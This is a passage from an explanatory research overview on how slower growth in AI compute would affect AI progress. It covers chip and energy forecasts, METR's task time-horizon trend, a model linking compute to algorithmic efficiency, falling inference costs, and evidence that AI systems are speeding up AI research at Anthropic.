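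Other forecasts start from how many chips the industry can make. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25 times a year through 2027, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million. It attributed 1.35 times a year to better chips and 1.65 times to higher production. If production stopped growing, the compute produced each year would double every 2.3 years. Constant production isn't quite the same as constant spending, because if margins fell, the same money would buy more chips.

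Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, predicts that limited production will slow the growth of AI compute. It identifies the main bottleneck as the supply of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. It projects that world AI capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031, with growth slowing from around 2.2 times a year to 1.25 by then.

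This slowdown is milder than the gigawatt figures suggest, because they don't include improvements in computing per watt. If those continue at 1.34 times a year, computing power would still grow about 1.7 times in 2031, a rate that doubles it every 16 months. Spending would not be flat either. Growing 1.25 times to 370 gigawatts means adding 74 gigawatts in a year. At the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for a typical large site, this would cost about $2.8 trillion, nearly three times the industry's spending in 2026.

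*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's spending forecasts, as reported in the press, which imply that the company's compute will grow at about its past rate until 2028 and then slow. The paper holds growth after 2030 at the 2029–2030 rate. That rate includes any spending increase OpenAI expected in those years, so growth on the slower path doesn't come from hardware alone.

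Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* concludes that compute and investment will probably keep growing exponentially until 2030, though investors, regulation or shortages of chips and energy could interrupt this growth. If spending leveled off in 2030 and chips lasted six years, the world's compute stock wouldn't settle into doubling about every two years until around 2036.

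## How would slower compute growth affect AI progress?

Slower compute growth would probably slow AI progress. How much depends on whether researchers can keep improving algorithms without using more and more compute for experiments. In the main attempt to calculate the effect, if compute grows half as fast, the length of tasks AI can complete also grows half as fast. That calculation leaves out research done by AI systems, which by late 2026 seemed to be speeding up progress at Anthropic.

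### From compute to task length

One measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon. An AI system has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. On software tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew by a factor of about 3.3 each year.

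In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimate how a compute slowdown would affect this trend. They first assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the operations, efficiency triples.

They then assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments:

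yearly gain in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1−β) × (experimental compute)^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If experimental compute grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. If efficiency grew faster than this, improvements would get harder to find more quickly than the extra experiments could offset, and its growth would slow. If it grew more slowly, the extra experiments would more than offset the added difficulty, and its growth would speed up.

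If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two assumptions combine into

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where all growth rates are logarithmic and γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute. The paper estimates γ at 0.454, so tenfold more training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. It cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The horizon should therefore grow at 0.89 times the rate of compute, and in OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025 the two rates were nearly equal. If spending stayed flat and compute doubled every two years, the horizon would eventually double every 24 to 27 months instead of every seven.

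The model leaves out research labour, whether human or AI. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker think compute is plausibly the scarcer input, and leaving out labour keeps the mathematics simple. But this omission also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster without more compute.

### The projected delays

If compute growth slows after about 2028, as in OpenAI's spending forecasts, AI systems would be able to complete tasks that take people a week, with 50% reliability, two years later than the past trend implies. They would reach month-long tasks at the same reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies.

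A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If compute growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that was one year away takes two years instead of one, and a milestone that was four years away takes eight instead of four.

These dates assume that the horizon would otherwise have kept doubling every seven months. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the horizon's growth had already accelerated by 40% in October 2024. If this faster growth continues until compute growth slows, AI systems will pass more milestones before the slowdown, which will shorten or eliminate the delays.

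### How well the model holds up

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use essentially the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so their time horizons should rise with compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its training compute.

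The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. If the forecast accounts for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. The result is therefore sensitive to the flattening, which the data only weakly support.

The test can't show whether better algorithms require more experimental compute, because the algorithms within a family are the same. The historical trend can't show this either, because compute and research staff both grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, and either could have driven the improvement in algorithms.

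As a check, the paper adds human labour as a second input, with OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, a small change because staff numbers grow slowly. If AI made the effective research workforce grow fivefold a year, the slowdown under the same formula would be roughly a third.

The assumption that past growth was steady is also doubtful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports an acceleration in three of four measures of progress, including the time horizon. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. Compute growth did not accelerate to match, so a change in training methods seems to have altered the relationship between compute and the time horizon, which was assumed to be constant.

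Time horizons also measure progress unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated them for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. AI systems passed through that easier range during the years on which the seven-month trend is based, so the trend may overstate how much the horizon grows with more compute.

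### Better algorithms on the same compute

Algorithmic progress could offset much of a slowdown in compute growth if it continued at its past pace without more experiments. The paper's own figures imply that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5 times a year (95% interval: about 2 to 37). *The Closing Window* (2026) puts published estimates at 3 to 60 times a year.

The estimates around 3 or 4 agree less than they seem to. Of the three listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one measures the compute needed for training, one measures the cost of running finished models, and one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive.

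The table shows how much the assumption about algorithms matters. It uses the paper's time-horizon estimates, which imply that training compute has grown by a factor of about 3.9 a year. It also sets β to 1, so with fixed experimental compute, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the last.

| Growth of compute from now on | Growth of time horizon in five years, if algorithms depend on experimental compute | Same, if algorithms keep improving 3.5 times a year |
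|---|---|---|
| 3.9 times a year | 380-fold | 380-fold |
| 1.41 times a year | 8-fold | 39-fold |
| None | 2.5-fold | 18-fold |

The middle row represents flat spending, except that compute growth drops at once instead of over several years. Even if algorithmic progress depends on compute, the horizon keeps getting longer when compute is frozen, because researchers can still run new experiments on the same chips.

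Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" if compute growth slows around 2029, partly because companies can still research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. The table is consistent with that view, but an 8-fold gain instead of a 380-fold one would still be a drastic slowdown.

### The falling cost of existing abilities

AI would also become cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 onwards. For the models offering the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

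Part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and from competition between sellers. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues studied models that anyone can download and run, because competition should keep profit margins on these low. They then adjusted for falling hardware prices, which left an improvement of about 3-fold a year. If that rate continued while hardware price-performance improved 1.41-fold a year, the amount of AI work of a given quality that a fixed budget could run would grow about 4.2-fold a year.

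These savings help users more directly than they advance the frontier. The total cost of running the benchmarks stayed level or rose, because newer models were larger and generated more text to reach higher scores. The cost of reaching high scores on the science test fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for low scores. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that one reason may be distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Developers have to train the larger model first, so some of these savings could disappear if the largest models stopped growing.

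### Improvements that need larger training runs

Some better algorithms may help only when training runs grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with training compute, while the gains from many other innovations depend little on it. At small scales, algorithms have improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied.

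Suppose a new design's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that advantage grows 1.6-fold a year without anyone having a new idea. Researchers measuring efficiency would count this growth as algorithmic progress, but it would stop when training compute stopped growing.

This is a separate reason to expect slower compute growth to slow AI progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker link algorithmic progress to the compute researchers use for experiments, whereas these gains depend on the size of the final training run. A developer could have plenty of compute for experiments and still lose these gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* agrees that many past improvements worked this way, but considers this only weak evidence that past rates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to future rates.

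### AI as a researcher

The strongest challenge to the model comes from evidence about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

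Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Including models from other laboratories lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

If the overall pace of AI progress has doubled, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that because algorithms supply only part of overall progress, they would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, this would require 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly 10 times because ideas get harder to find, which is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

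But METR's finding about *training* compute leaves open how much of the acceleration came from extra *experimental* compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would want to give them more compute to test their ideas. Counting that likely increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress then takes 3.5 times the labour if compute stays the same, but twice the labour if compute doubles too. Tadepalli infers the increase in experimental compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the argument gives a reason to doubt the 80% figure more than it measures the true share.

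Formulas like this one also assume that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why this assumption may fail. If labour and experiments are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, additional AI systems working as researchers would soon be held up by a lack of chips for experiments. These systems also need chips to run on, so a compute slowdown could limit their number as well as their experiments.

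Davidson (2026) seems right to conclude, in *Updates from METR report*, that Anthropic's results count against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth accelerates too, but don't test the more moderate view that compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. The compute slowdown in OpenAI's forecasts comes later. If they are right about 2027, the time-horizon model will stop applying before the slowdown it describes begins.

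### What would settle the question

To settle how much algorithmic progress depends on growing experimental compute, researchers would need to observe how fast algorithms improve when that compute stops growing but research labour, human or AI, keeps increasing. Under the time-horizon model with β at 1, yearly efficiency gains would fall from 3.5-fold to about 2.3-fold in the first year and 1.4-fold in the third. If the gains stayed near 3.5-fold, progress at that pace would not require growing experimental compute.

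An industry-wide slowdown would be a better test of how compute growth affects AI progress than a slowdown at one company, which could borrow ideas from rivals whose compute was still growing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes how quickly labs could catch up with one another if innovations are easy to copy.

Researchers would also have to compare models trained with equal compute, at several scales, to separate the effect of fewer experiments from that of smaller training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates capability gains at fixed training compute, but has too little data to tell whether those gains depend on scale. Such comparisons may get harder. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research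 are becoming more difficult to measure.
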